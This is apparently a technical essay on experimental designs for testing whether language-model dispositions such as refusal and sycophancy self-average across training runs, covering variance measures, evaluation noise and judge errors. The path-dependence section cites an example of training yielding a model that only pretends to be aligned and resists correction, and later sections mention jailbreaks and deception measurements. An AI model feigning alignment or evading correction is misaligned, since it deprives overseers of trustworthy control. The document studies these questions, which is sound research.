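# Experimental designs for testing whether behavioral dispositions self-average

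## Dispositions, training runs and the meaning of self-averaging

Self-averaging is a concept from the physics of disordered materials. A quantity self-averages if its variation between random instances of a system, relative to its mean, vanishes as the system grows. The concept applies to neural networks because training is partly random. A developer who trains a language model twice with the same code and settings gets two models with different weights and perhaps different behavior. Suppose one of them refuses 12% of borderline medical questions in tests. Whether that figure also holds for the other model depends on how much refusal varies between training runs. This variation becomes negligible in large enough models if refusal self-averages, but otherwise the two models can differ at any size.

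### Terms

A disposition is a trained model's stable tendency to behave in a certain way over a stated class of situations, and experimenters measure it as a rate or a score. The class is part of the definition, so a model's tendency to refuse medical questions and its tendency to refuse questions about explosives are two dispositions, and one could self-average without the other.

A recipe is everything about training that someone deliberately chooses: the architecture, the data source, the hyperparameters (numerical settings such as the learning rate) and the post-training procedure, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. A run is one complete execution of a recipe and produces one trained model. The seed is the number that fixes one or more of a run's random draws.

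Training runs that use the same recipe can differ because of four sources of randomness. Initialization is the random choice of weights before training starts. Data order is the order in which the model receives the examples. The data sample is the particular set of examples drawn from the data source. Hardware nondeterminism arises because parallel chips do not always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding errors, so even two runs with the same seed can diverge.

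Two measured rates can also differ when the underlying dispositions are the same. Evaluation noise is the variation in a measured disposition when the experimenter retests the same trained model, for instance because the model samples its answers at random. Run-to-run variance, written V below, is the variance of a disposition across runs of one recipe, with evaluation noise removed.

### Self-averaging in disordered systems

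In a magnet with impurities, the strength of the coupling between neighboring atoms varies from place to place but stays fixed during an experiment. Physicists call this fixed randomness quenched disorder. Two pieces of the same alloy have the same composition but different arrangements of strong and weak bonds, so their measured magnetizations can differ. Heat also makes the magnetization of each piece fluctuate. *Lack of Self-Averaging in Critical Disordered Systems* (Wiseman and Domany, 1995) separates these two sources of variation by averaging each simulated sample over time to remove the thermal fluctuations before computing the variance between samples. Here, evaluation noise corresponds to the thermal fluctuations, and run-to-run variance to the variance between samples.

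The standard measure of self-averaging is the relative variance, R = V/m², where V and m are the variance and mean of the quantity over all samples. Wiseman and Domany (1998), in *Self-Averaging, Distribution of Pseudo-Critical Temperatures and Finite Size Scaling*, say that a system self-averages if R goes to zero as the system's size N goes to infinity, and lacks self-averaging if R settles at a constant above zero. If R ∝ N^(−a), where a is the decay exponent, self-averaging is strong when a = 1, weak when a is between 0 and 1, and absent when a = 0.

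The exponent of 1 comes from adding up independent parts. Let a quantity be the sum of N independent parts, each with mean μ and variance σ². The sum has mean Nμ and variance Nσ², so

R = Nσ² / (Nμ)² = σ² / (Nμ²).

If each part equals 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, then σ²/μ² is 4 and R is 4/N. The typical deviation (the square root of R) is 20% of the mean with 100 parts and 2% with 10,000. Physicists apply the same reasoning to a magnet by imagining it divided into blocks that hardly influence one another. Wiseman and Domany trace this argument to Brout.

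This result depends on the parts being independent, and even a weak correlation between them can prevent self-averaging. If every pair of parts has correlation ρ, the variance of the sum is Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ), and R approaches ρσ²/μ² instead of zero as N grows. In the example above, a correlation of just 0.01 makes R level off near 0.04. This is a relative spread of 20%, the same as for 100 independent parts, and adding more parts does not reduce it further.

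*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) defines self-averaging slightly differently, in terms of probability. Under its definition, a quantity self-averages if it lies within ε(N) of its average with probability 1 − ε(N), for some ε(N) that shrinks to zero. This holds whenever R goes to zero, but it can also hold when R does not, because a few extreme instances can keep R from going to zero even if nearly all the others are close to the mean. For a behavior rate, which cannot exceed 1, the two definitions agree as long as the mean does not shrink toward zero.

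### Why the property can fail

A magnet's critical point is the temperature at which it passes from one phase to another, for example from magnetized to unmagnetized. Its correlation length is the distance over which the state of one region is linked to that of another. Far from the critical point, the correlation length is short, and a large sample contains many independent blocks. At the critical point, the correlation length grows as large as the sample, so a bigger sample does not contain more independent blocks and the argument for a = 1 does not apply.

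How R changes with size then depends on the disorder. In *Absence of Self-Averaging and Universal Fluctuations in Random Systems Near Critical Points*, Aharony and Harris (1996) calculated that R still decays, as a small power of the size, if the disorder leaves the character of the transition unchanged. If the disorder does change the transition, R tends to a constant, and the distribution of the quantity keeps the same non-Gaussian shape at every size. Wiseman and Domany had earlier proposed a theory that predicted weak self-averaging in this second case too. But in their 1998 simulations of a cubic magnet with missing atoms, R tended to a constant that did not depend on the share of atoms missing.

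They also simulated a square lattice on which the disorder leaves the transition unchanged. There R did fall as the lattice grew, in good agreement with the prediction that it scales as the side length to the power of about −0.54. The number of sites is the side length squared, so the decay exponent a is about 0.27. At that rate, halving R takes about thirteen times as many sites, whereas a strongly self-averaging system needs only twice as many.

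Self-averaging is a property of individual quantities, so a system can have it for one quantity and lack it for another. In the 1995 simulations, Wiseman and Domany found that the energy self-averaged weakly at the critical point, while the magnetization of the same systems did not self-average. Self-averaging can also fail away from a critical point, as it does in glasses throughout their ordered phase, according to *Lack of Self Averaging and Finite Size Scaling in Critical Disordered Systems*.

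The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, a standard model of a magnetic glass that also serves as a toy neural network, has some properties that self-average and others that do not. Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli (2013), in *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data*, describe its low-temperature states as valleys in a landscape. The free energy, a single number for the whole system, self-averages, but the distribution of overlaps, which measures how similar pairs of typical states are, does so only if there is one valley (not counting its mirror image). The pattern of activity at the bottom of a valley depends on the detailed couplings, and very small changes in those couplings move the valleys a long way. An overall figure can therefore be nearly the same in every instance even when much of the underlying detail differs.

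### From magnets to training runs

Physicists have long treated learning as a disordered system. In the version that Advani and colleagues review, the training examples correspond directly to quenched disorder, and the weights are the parts that move. Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon (1997), in *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*, tested self-averaging over training sets in a very simple network, a perceptron (a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes). They trained it on between 500 and 20,000 random training sets per setting, and increased the number of inputs and the number of examples P together, in fixed proportion. The variance of the error rate on new inputs fell as 1/P. Since the mean error tends to a fixed value above zero in this limit, R also falls as 1/P, which is strong self-averaging.

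Initialization and data order fit the theory less neatly. Initialization resembles the starting condition of a physical system, and data order resembles the noise that acts on it afterwards. If the training objective has a single minimum, as the perceptron analysis assumes, the starting weights don't affect the result because every start leads to the same place. Large networks, however, have many solutions. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, the barriers between valleys become infinitely high as the system grows, so a system never leaves the valley it starts in. Experiments are needed to determine which case training resembles, and the answer may differ between dispositions. Hardware nondeterminism has no obvious counterpart in the theory other than very weak extra noise.

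Some evidence on initialization comes from *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019). Geiger, Jacot and colleagues trained networks of many sizes to tell odd from even handwritten digits, with 20 runs per size. Each training step used the whole training set, which removed data order as a source of randomness. The test errors of individual runs lay close to their average. They concluded from a plot of the runs that test error self-averages, but did not fit R against size. They also found that the random fluctuations in a network's output appear to diverge at the size where it has only just enough parameters to fit its training data, which resembles a critical point.

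Both experiments measure error on the task the network was trained for, so they provide limited evidence about dispositions. Training pushes every run toward low error, but it need not push every run toward the same rate of flattery. Energy and magnetization can easily differ in whether they self-average within the same magnet, so it would be rash to infer that flattery rates agree across runs because error rates do.

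The experiments also differ in how they define size. Geiger and colleagues count parameters, while Buhot and colleagues increase inputs and examples together. For a language model, N could be the width of the layers, the parameter count or the number of training examples, and theories of wide networks predict decay rates for some of these choices. The choice can affect whether a disposition appears to self-average. For example, widening a network while its training set stays small might well shrink the differences due to initialization but not those due to the data sample, so R would fall for a while and then level off.

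The relative-variance test has recently come back into use for neural networks, though not for behavior. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (Martin, 2026) applies it to the weight matrices of individual layers. The eigenvalues derived from such a matrix often follow a power law, and Martin hypothesizes that an exponent near 2 marks the boundary between self-averaging and overfitting, and that learning is strongest there. If so, well-trained networks are close to the point where self-averaging fails. This would not imply that their refusal rates vary between runs, since the hypothesis is about layers and how well a model generalizes from its training sample.

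### What depends on the answer

If a physical system self-averages, one very large sample represents all the others. If it does not, Wiseman and Domany point out, measuring a single sample gives no meaningful result however large the sample is, so the experimenter has to measure many. The same holds for models. If a disposition self-averages, a developer can test one large run and attribute the result to the recipe, and another laboratory that follows the recipe can expect nearly the same figure. If the disposition does not self-average, the result applies only to the model tested, and every new run needs its own test, even when nobody has deliberately changed anything.

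Whether dispositions self-average also affects what a theory of training could predict. Physicists can compute the free energy of a disordered magnet without knowing where its impurities lie, because the average over all arrangements is correct for almost any single one. A theory of how training produces dispositions could likewise leave out seeds and data order if the dispositions self-average. Otherwise, it could predict at most a distribution of outcomes from a training recipe.

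In practice, the level of R matters as well as its decay exponent. A disposition whose R stays at 0.0001 is not self-averaging, yet its runs typically differ from the mean by only 1%, which few people would care about. A strongly self-averaging disposition can still vary a great deal between runs at every size that anyone can afford to train. The exponent matters most for the largest models, where repeated runs cost so much that extrapolating from smaller models may be the only way to estimate the spread.

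### Path dependence

AI alignment researchers have discussed a closely related question, which they call path dependence. Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger define it as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of the training process and its dynamics. At the high extreme, the outcome depends on which internal circuits a network happens to form early on, and these circuits differ between runs and survive to the end of training. Different runs and similar setups produce much the same model at the low extreme, where late training often completely replaces the early circuits.

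Neither extreme is safer in every respect. High path dependence makes it useful to inspect a model halfway through training, since what the inspector finds will probably last. But it also means that two laboratories using nearly the same procedure may produce models that behave differently. Hebbar and Hubinger give an example in which small early events determine whether training produces a model that accepts correction or one that only pretends to be aligned.

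They break the idea into separate questions for experiment, two of which bear directly on self-averaging. One is how much the final models differ, both internally and in how they generalize, when someone trains a model several times with different seeds. The other is whether those differences form a continuous spectrum or a few distinct clusters. As an example of clustering, they imagine a model that answers five related reasoning questions all with "yes" or all with "no", but never with a mixture. If outcomes cluster like this, an average over runs would describe any single run poorly.

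Hebbar and Hubinger are mostly agnostic about which extreme is closer to the truth. They expect the answer to vary with task and architecture, but they also suspect that a general factor links the various aspects of path dependence, though they say they have no proof. A later post, *speculation on path dependance in large language models*, suggests instead that some aspects of behavior depend heavily on the path and others much less. This is only a guess, but it fits what physicists found in magnets, where the answer varied from one quantity to another.

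Path dependence differs from self-averaging in two ways. Path dependence includes sensitivity to small deliberate changes in the training setup, whereas self-averaging concerns only the random differences between runs of one recipe. An experimenter can also measure variance across runs at a single model size, but self-averaging is a claim about how that variance changes as N grows. A disposition could vary widely across runs of a small model and hardly at all across runs of a large one, so high path dependence at one size does not rule out self-averaging.

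## Choosing a disposition measure and removing evaluation noise

A test of self-averaging needs a number for each run, and the choice of number can decide the result. The same trained models may seem to self-average when the experimenter counts refusals but not when they count compliance. R can also fall with size merely because the evaluation has become longer or the grading less accurate.

### Average rates and response profiles

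The usual measure is an average rate, such as the share of responses in which a model flatters the user. A response profile lists the model's rate for each prompt. Two runs can have the same average rate but different profiles, for example if one model flatters people about bad poems and the other about bad business plans.

Changes on individual prompts can cancel almost completely in an average. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) compared models' answers to benchmark questions with and without 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words in front. The average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same to within a tenth of a point. Excluding sampling noise, however, its accuracy on a single question moved by 4.3 points on average, up or down, and fell by 19.7 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. This experiment changed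 only the prompts, but retraining can also change individual results. Repeated runs of BERT, an early language model, disagree on individual instances, and *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that a new pretraining run changes which jailbreaks work.

Averaging over several kinds of behavior also hides differences. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, scored 104 fine-tuned models on eight behaviors, including deception and sycophancy, and on a standard eight-question test of misalignment. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates on the standard test, the median gap on the behavior where the pair differed most was 0.28, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible worsening. Measurement error alone would produce a gap of about 0.07. This is a reason to define a disposition narrowly,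 but the models came from different training recipes, so the result doesn't measure variation between runs of the same recipe.

Averaging over prompts also reduces run-to-run variance in a way that has nothing to do with the size of the model. The formula for correlated parts applies again, with the m prompts of a test as the parts. If the rate on each prompt has variance v across runs and any two prompts have correlation ρ, then

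V = (v/m)(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If v is 0.04 (a standard deviation of 20 points per prompt) and ρ is zero, the average has a standard deviation across runs of 2 points on a test of 100 prompts and 0.2 points on a test of 10,000. If ρ is 0.01, the standard deviation levels off at 2 points as the test gets longer. With ρ at zero, an experimenter who tested small models on 100 prompts and large ones on 10,000 would see V fall a hundredfold even if the models did not differ. So the prompt set must be the same at every model size, unless the experimenter estimates what V would be with unlimited prompts.

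The first hypothesis to test is that the average rate self-averages, meaning that its R goes to zero as N grows. The second is that the profile becomes reproducible, meaning that v also goes to zero, so two large runs behave alike on each prompt. As in the magnetic glass, the first can hold without the second.

### Where zero lies

Because R divides by the squared mean, it depends on which outcome counts as zero. If a model complies with 2% of harmful requests on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across runs, R is (1/2)², or 0.25. If the experimenter measures the refusal rate from the same responses instead, the mean is 98%, the standard deviation is still 1 point, and R is (1/98)², or about 0.0001.

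This choice can reverse the conclusion about size. Suppose that compliance falls from 20% in small models to 2% in large ones, and that its standard deviation falls in proportion, from 4 points to 0.4. Four measures of the spread give four different trends:

| Measure | Small models (20%) | Large models (2%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| R of the compliance rate | 0.04 | 0.04 | none |
| R of the refusal rate | 0.0025 | 0.000017 | falls 150-fold |
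| Variance of the log-odds | 0.063 | 0.042 | falls 1.5-fold |
| V / p(1 − p) | 0.010 | 0.0008 | falls 12-fold |

The first two rows are both correct. A company can rely on a single large run to estimate what share of harmful requests its model will refuse, but not to predict the number of harmful answers, because that number still typically differs from the mean by 20%.

The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Swapping refusal for compliance only reverses their sign, so their variance is unchanged. That variance is approximately V/(p(1 − p))², which is close to the R of either outcome when that outcome is rare. The experimenter should use this variance without dividing it by the squared mean of the log-odds, which is zero at a rate of 50%.

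Log-odds are misleading when a rate is so low that some runs produce no examples of the behavior. Zero harmful answers in 400 would give log-odds of minus infinity, so analysts commonly add 0.5 to the counts of both harmful and harmless answers. Going from zero harmful answers to one then raises the log-odds by 1.1, while going from 40 to 41 raises them by only 0.03. At very low rates, the variance of the log-odds is therefore largely counting noise.

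Dividing V by p(1 − p) also treats the two outcomes alike. The divisor is the largest variance a rate with mean p can have, which occurs when every run shows the behavior either always or never. The ratio therefore lies between 0 and 1. It equals the correlation between two responses from the same run to separately drawn prompts. But it makes rare behaviors look stable. If half the runs show a behavior in 0.2% of responses and the other half never show it, the ratio is only 0.001, although the runs clearly differ.

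A third remedy compares the variation between runs of one recipe with the variation between recipes. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from recipes, so a value near 1 means that the choice of recipe matters much more than chance. This suits a developer who is deciding between recipes, but the result depends on which recipes are compared. If recipes differ with a standard deviation of 4 points and runs with one of 2, recipes account for 80% of the variance. Adding a few extreme recipes could raise that to 96% with no change in the variation between runs. If different recipes gave increasingly similar results as models grew, the intraclass correlation would fall even though V stayed constant. The share is also hard to estimate. Chang and colleagues estimated that pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in average non-refusal rates, but even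 with 25 data recipes the 95% interval ran from 12% to 70%.

Some experimenters measure the change from a starting model instead of a rate, which again shifts the measure's zero point. Domingues and colleagues divide the rise in a behavior by its headroom, the most it could have risen. When the headroom is fixed, dividing by it doesn't change R, but subtracting the starting rate does. If a behavior starts at 50% and reaches 60% with a standard deviation of 2 points, R is about 0.001 for the final rate and 0.04 for the increase.

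For most dispositions, the variance of the log-odds is the best default because it does not depend on which outcome the experimenter counts. Also publishing the mean and V at every size lets readers recompute R with a different zero point. If the trend has the same direction on every scale, the choice of measure matters little. If the direction differs between scales, as in the table, the conclusion holds only for the quantity the experimenter chose, and it is best to choose before seeing the results.

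Changing the scale does not help when a measure has reached its limit. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The Greek share of its reasoning text was 1.00 every time, while accuracy ranged from 68.7% to 76.4%. They acknowledge that variance at a ceiling is low partly by definition, and regard the length of the reasoning (132, 148 and 152 words) as better evidence that behavior is stable. However, calculated from their figures, the standard deviation is about 7% of the mean for length and 6% for accuracy. Three runs are too few to separate such similar numbers, but they give no reason to think that length is steadier than accuracy.

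### Discrete and continuous scores

Continuous scores might avoid some of these problems, because they record how strongly a model favors an answer, not just which one it picks. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) made an early large comparison of continuous and discrete scores in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the initialization, and tested them on 13 benchmarks. The discrete score was usually the percentage of correct answers. On multiple-choice tests, the continuous score was the probability the model assigned to an answer.

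Madaan and colleagues compared the scores by their signal-to-noise ratio, the mean divided by the standard deviation across runs. This ratio equals 1/√R, so a high ratio means a low R. On every benchmark that had both a continuous and a discrete score, the continuous score had the higher ratio. On ARC-C, a set of school science questions, the ratio was 382 for the continuous score and 46 for the discrete one.

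Much of that advantage comes from measuring both means from zero instead of from chance. A model that guesses uniformly gets 25% of four-option questions right on average and assigns each option a probability of 0.25. The ten runs averaged 39.71% on the discrete score and 0.2684 on the continuous one, so almost all of the continuous mean is what a guessing model would get. The table shows both means with chance subtracted. The last two columns are calculated from the published table, and Madaan and colleagues do not report them.

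| Benchmark | Chance | Discrete, published | Continuous, published | Discrete, above chance | Continuous, above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C | 25% | 46 | 382 | 17 | 26 |
| COPA | 50% | 39 | 662 | 14 | 46 |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 608 | 1,921 | 391 | 226 |
| PIQA | 50% | 199 | 1,641 | 70 | 53 |

On ARC-C the eightfold advantage shrinks to between 1.5 and 1.6. On HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of common sense, the discrete score does better. Continuous scores still improved more steadily during training on most of the benchmarks. For a disposition, a developer could likewise record the probability that a model assigns to a sycophantic option. That would remove the noise from sampling an answer, but the developer would still have to decide what probability counts as no sycophancy. The probabilities a model assigns to fixed options also may not match what it writes in free responses.

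The same experiment shows what happens when a test is too hard for small models. In the standard format of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, models choose among lettered options, and the ten runs averaged 25.9%, barely above chance. When the models rated the text of each answer, they averaged 37.5%, and the standard deviation across runs was less than half as large. Large, fully trained models do better in the standard format, and in a separate run by Madaan and colleagues with 13 billion parameters, the score in that format jumped after about 800 billion tokens. A plot of R against model size in the standard format would mostly show the model size at which models learn to handle lettered options.

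Tests of dispositions can also mistake a lack of capability for a disposition. A small model may fail to flatter because it has not understood what the user wants to hear, and a damaged one may give dangerous advice because it can no longer tell that the advice is dangerous. Domingues and colleagues therefore measured capability separately and flagged any model whose capability score fell by more than 5 percentage points while its misalignment rose. The model with the largest rise in misalignment had lost 6.7 points. A test of self-averaging needs a similar check at each model size, and the fit should exclude sizes at which models cannot do the task at all.

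### Subtracting evaluation noise

A model's measured rate varies between evaluations even without retraining. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models through mathematics tests 20 times each with different sampling seeds. On tests of 30 and 40 problems, scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. An experimenter who trained several models and tested each once would mistake all of this sampling noise for variance between training runs.

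The law of total variance separates the two. Let P be a run's true rate and P̂ the rate measured from n responses. Then

Var(P̂) = Var(E[P̂ | run]) + E[Var(P̂ | run)].

The first term is the variance of the true rates, which is V. The second is the evaluation noise, averaged over runs. If each response comes from a freshly drawn prompt and shows the behavior with probability P, the noise for one run is P(1 − P)/n. With p as the mean rate, this gives

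V ≈ Var(P̂) − p(1 − p)/n.

If the mean rate is 10%, each run gives 400 responses, and the observed standard deviation across runs is 2 points, the noise has variance 0.1 × 0.9/400 = 0.000225, or a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance leaves 4 − 2.25 = 1.75 squared points, so the true standard deviation is about 1.3 points. More than half of the observed variance was noise, and removing it lowers R from 0.04 to about 0.018.

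Correcting for evaluation noise matters even more for estimating how R changes with model size than for estimating R at a single size. Noise alone adds (1 − p)/(np) to R, where p is the rate of the behavior and n is the number of responses, and this term shrinks as the rate rises. With 400 responses, it is 0.0475 at a rate of 5% and 0.01 at a rate of 20%. If larger models show a behavior more often, the uncorrected R can fall almost fivefold even when all runs of each size are identical. Over a hundredfold increase in parameters, that fall would look like a decay exponent of about 0.34, a plausible value for weak self-averaging. If the behavior becomes rarer with size, the noise term instead pushes the uncorrected R upward.

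Subtracting the binomial variance p(1 − p)/n removes too much when every run answers the same prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the variance of a single response into two parts. Prediction variance comes from sampling different answers to the same prompt, and equals the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the model's rate on prompt i. Data variance comes from which prompts were drawn, and equals the variance of the pᵢ. The two add up to p(1 − p). When the prompts are fixed, only prediction variance makes repeated tests of the same model differ.

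The difference can be large. Suppose the same 400 responses are five answers to each of 80 fixed prompts. If the model shows the behavior half the time on a fifth of the prompts and never on the rest, its rate is still 10%, but the prediction variance is only 0.05. The noise then has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and the corrected spread across runs is about 1.7 points instead of 1.3.

Estimating prediction variance requires at least two responses per prompt, because variation can't be measured from a single response. With K responses per prompt, the sum of squared deviations has to be divided by K − 1. Dividing by K introduces an error that does not shrink as the number of prompts grows. In a test with five answers per question, Wang found that omitting the small-sample correction made estimates of the data variance between two models wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

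Estimating noise by running the whole test a few times and comparing the totals also wastes data. In a simulation with 100 questions and five answers to each, Wang found that this estimate had about 500 times the variance of one calculated from the variation in answers within each question. Sampling is independent across questions, so each question provides its own estimate of the noise. Wang adds that the question-by-question method does not work for variation across training seeds, because a new training run can shift the answers to many questions together, and a test of self-averaging is designed to detect those shared shifts.

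Some variation in testing does not average out with more responses. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested identical models on five computing clusters, scores on the 30-problem test differed by up to 8 points. Sampling temperature also affected the mean and spread of the scores. If large models run on different chips from small ones, or at another temperature, any resulting difference in scores will look like an effect of model size. The simplest way to prevent this is to test all runs with the same software, hardware and settings.

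After the subtraction, V sometimes comes out negative, especially if the true variance is small. Replacing negative values with zero overestimates V on average, most strongly at the sizes where V is lowest. V would then appear to level off even for a self-averaging disposition. It is better to keep the negative estimates with their error bars.

### From the test prompts to the class of situations

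Giving every run the same prompts reduces noise and makes runs easier to compare. But these prompts are only a sample from the class of situations a disposition covers, so runs could differ on them and still agree over the whole class.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found this for image classifiers. Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small labeled images, and measured accuracy on its 10,000 test images. The standard deviation across runs was 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs with the highest accuracy on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their lead was almost entirely due to luck with particular images.

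Jordan derived a way to estimate the spread over the whole distribution from which the images came. For a test of n items, the estimate is

V = (n/(n − 1)) × [Var(test-set rate) − (1/n²) Σ Var(item i)],

where both variances are across runs. The variance of an average consists of the variances of the individual items and the covariances between them. The formula removes the first part, and what remains is the average covariance between pairs of different items. If some runs are really better than others, they do better on many items at once and the covariance is positive. If each item goes its own way, the covariance is near zero. For the fully trained networks, the estimated standard deviation over the distribution was 0.033 points, about a twentieth of the test-set variance.

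The formula also applies to dispositions, with prompts in place of images. It removes sampling noise even with one response per prompt, because a model's random choice of answer to one prompt does not affect its answer to another. The correction for fixed prompts needs at least two responses per prompt. But the prompts must be independent draws from the class. Many jailbreak collections combine a few dozen templates with a few hundred harmful requests, and two prompts that share a template will vary together because of it. In that case, the average should include only pairs that share neither template nor request.

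Skipping this correction can create a false trend in either direction. For two-class problems, Jordan proved that if a network's errors have a common calibration property, the variance of its error rate on a test set of n items is about e/(2n), where e is the mean error rate, and the true variation is negligible. The R of the error rate is then 1/(2ne). On 10,000 items, R rises from 0.0005 to 0.0025 as the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, so better models would seem to vary more between runs even though they are practically interchangeable.

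Sometimes the test-set spread reflects real differences between trained models. When Jordan fine-tuned two versions of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases, the smaller one behaved like the image classifiers: its standard deviation was 0.80 points on the test set and 0.21 over the distribution. Training was unstable for the larger one, and its standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation was real. Real variation also appeared when the test images were of a different kind from the training images. For a classifier trained on ordinary photographs, the standard deviation over the distribution was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches.

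The result for sketches is more relevant to safety testing because behavioral tests often use situations that were rare or absent in training, such as elaborate jailbreaks. On these, the runs may truly disagree. Jordan did not find out why unfamiliar test items increase the variance. Differences in refusal or flattery may therefore persist on a longer test, even though differences in accuracy disappeared.

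The prompt wordings used in a test are also a sample from a larger set of possible wordings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats both items and their wordings as random draws, with separate variance terms for each and for their interactions. This requires every wording to measure the same thing, so the task, answer format and scoring method must stay fixed. An experimenter could write several versions of each request and give all of them to every run. If runs differed on one wording but had the same average across wordings, the differences would come from the phrasing rather than the disposition.

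### Correlating response profiles

For profiles, the natural measure of agreement is the correlation between two runs' lists of rates. Each rate comes from a limited number of responses, so sampling noise lowers the correlation, and even two identical models' measured rates would not correlate perfectly.

Chang and colleagues correct for this with a method that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. They sampled 20 responses per prompt from each model, computed one profile from the odd-numbered responses and another from the even-numbered ones, and correlated the two. This split-half correlation, h, shows how well the model agrees with itself when each profile rests on ten responses. The reliability of the full profile, with all 20, is

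reliability = 2h/(1 + h).

The formula follows from the variances. If the true rates have variance S² across prompts and the noise in a full profile has variance E², the reliability is S²/(S² + E²). Halving the number of responses doubles the noise variance, so h is S²/(S² + 2E²), and substituting this into the formula gives the reliability. The noise in two models' profiles is independent, so it leaves their covariance unchanged. The observed correlation is therefore the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, and dividing by that square root recovers the true correlation. For example, if h is 0.80 for both models, each has a reliability of 0.89, and an observed correlation of 0.72 is corrected to 0.81.

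Reliability can change with model size. If larger models have rates close to 0 or 1 on most prompts, their profiles contain less noise and more spread. Their uncorrected correlations would then rise even if retraining changed their true profiles as much as it does in smaller models. Reliability falls when a behavior nearly disappears. If the average rate is 2% and true rates vary between prompts by only 2 points, 20 responses per prompt give a reliability of about 0.3. The correction then more than triples both the observed correlation and its error.

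Two runs can correlate highly without sharing anything peculiar to their recipe, because nearly all models refuse the plainest harmful requests and give in to the strongest jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues therefore estimate how strong each jailbreak template is and how hard each request is to refuse, and subtract both before comparing models. Correlation also ignores differences in the average compliance rate. A run that complies exactly three times as often as another on every prompt correlates with it perfectly, so experiments need to compare average rates as well as profiles.

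Profile measures other than correlation need their own correction. Zhang and colleagues used the average absolute change per question. Sampling noise makes this average positive even for an unchanged model, because absolute differences can't cancel out. They estimated the average change expected from noise alone by repeatedly drawing two sets of answers from the same pool and comparing them, then subtracted it. The same procedure would work for the average absolute difference between two runs. They also warned that a floor effect can produce a low value. GPT-4.1 seemed very stable on one difficult test, but it answered only 3.8% of the questions correctly and so had little room to change.

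### Errors by the judge

In most behavioral tests another language model, the judge, decides whether a response counts as flattery or refusal. Its mistakes affect R in a predictable way if they are equally common in every run. Let θ be the true rate, q₁ the judge's sensitivity (the share of real cases it detects) and q₀ its specificity (the share of other responses it correctly passes over). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relation for the judged rate:

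judged rate = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

The first factor, J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, shrinks the differences between runs, and the last term adds false positives to the mean. Both lower R. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that misses 10% of real cases and wrongly flags 30% of the others, so J is 0.6. If the true rate is 10% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the judged rate is 36% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and R drops from 0.04 to 0.001.

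A constant error of this kind would distort the level of R but would not by itself create a trend if the true rate stayed the same. A greater problem arises if the judge's accuracy depends on the size of the model it grades. Larger models may write longer and subtler answers, which are harder to classify. Suppose the true rate is 5% with a standard deviation of 1 point at every size, so that R is always 0.04. Suppose also that the judge detects 90% of real cases at every size, but wrongly flags 2% of other responses from small models and 10% from large ones. The judged R then falls almost sixfold, from 0.019 for small models to 0.003 for large ones, although the disposition does not self-average.

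If q₀ and q₁ are known, solving the relation for θ removes the bias. Experimenters estimate q₀ and q₁ by having people label a sample of responses. Each size needs its own labeled sample, since *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that sharing one calibration between models can give a corrected comparison the wrong sign. The variance of the corrected rate grows as 1/J², so a poor judge leaves very uncertain estimates even when q₀ and q₁ are known exactly. For the same number of responses, the variance is nearly three times as large at J = 0.6 as at J = 1.

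Judge errors can also differ between runs of one recipe, which adds to V. This may have happened in the three Greek-reasoning runs, where 10%, 41% and 3% of answers lacked the requested final line. The run with 41% was the one whose accuracy fell to 68.7%, and part of that drop may reflect the format of the answers rather than their content. In another of their tests, Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that the judge had failed correct answers because a processing bug had put a stray marker in front of them. Fixing the bug turned an apparent loss of grammatical skill into a gain.

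Profiles have the opposite problem. If two models give nearly the same response to a prompt and the judge misreads both, the shared error makes their profiles look more alike. Chang and colleagues checked for this by labeling 1,200 responses from four models by hand. With these labels, models from the same pretraining run still agreed more than models from different runs, but the gap in correlation was 0.156, compared with 0.203 using the judge's labels. The interval for the human estimate ran from 0.036 to 0.294, so it is unclear whether the judge exaggerated the gap.

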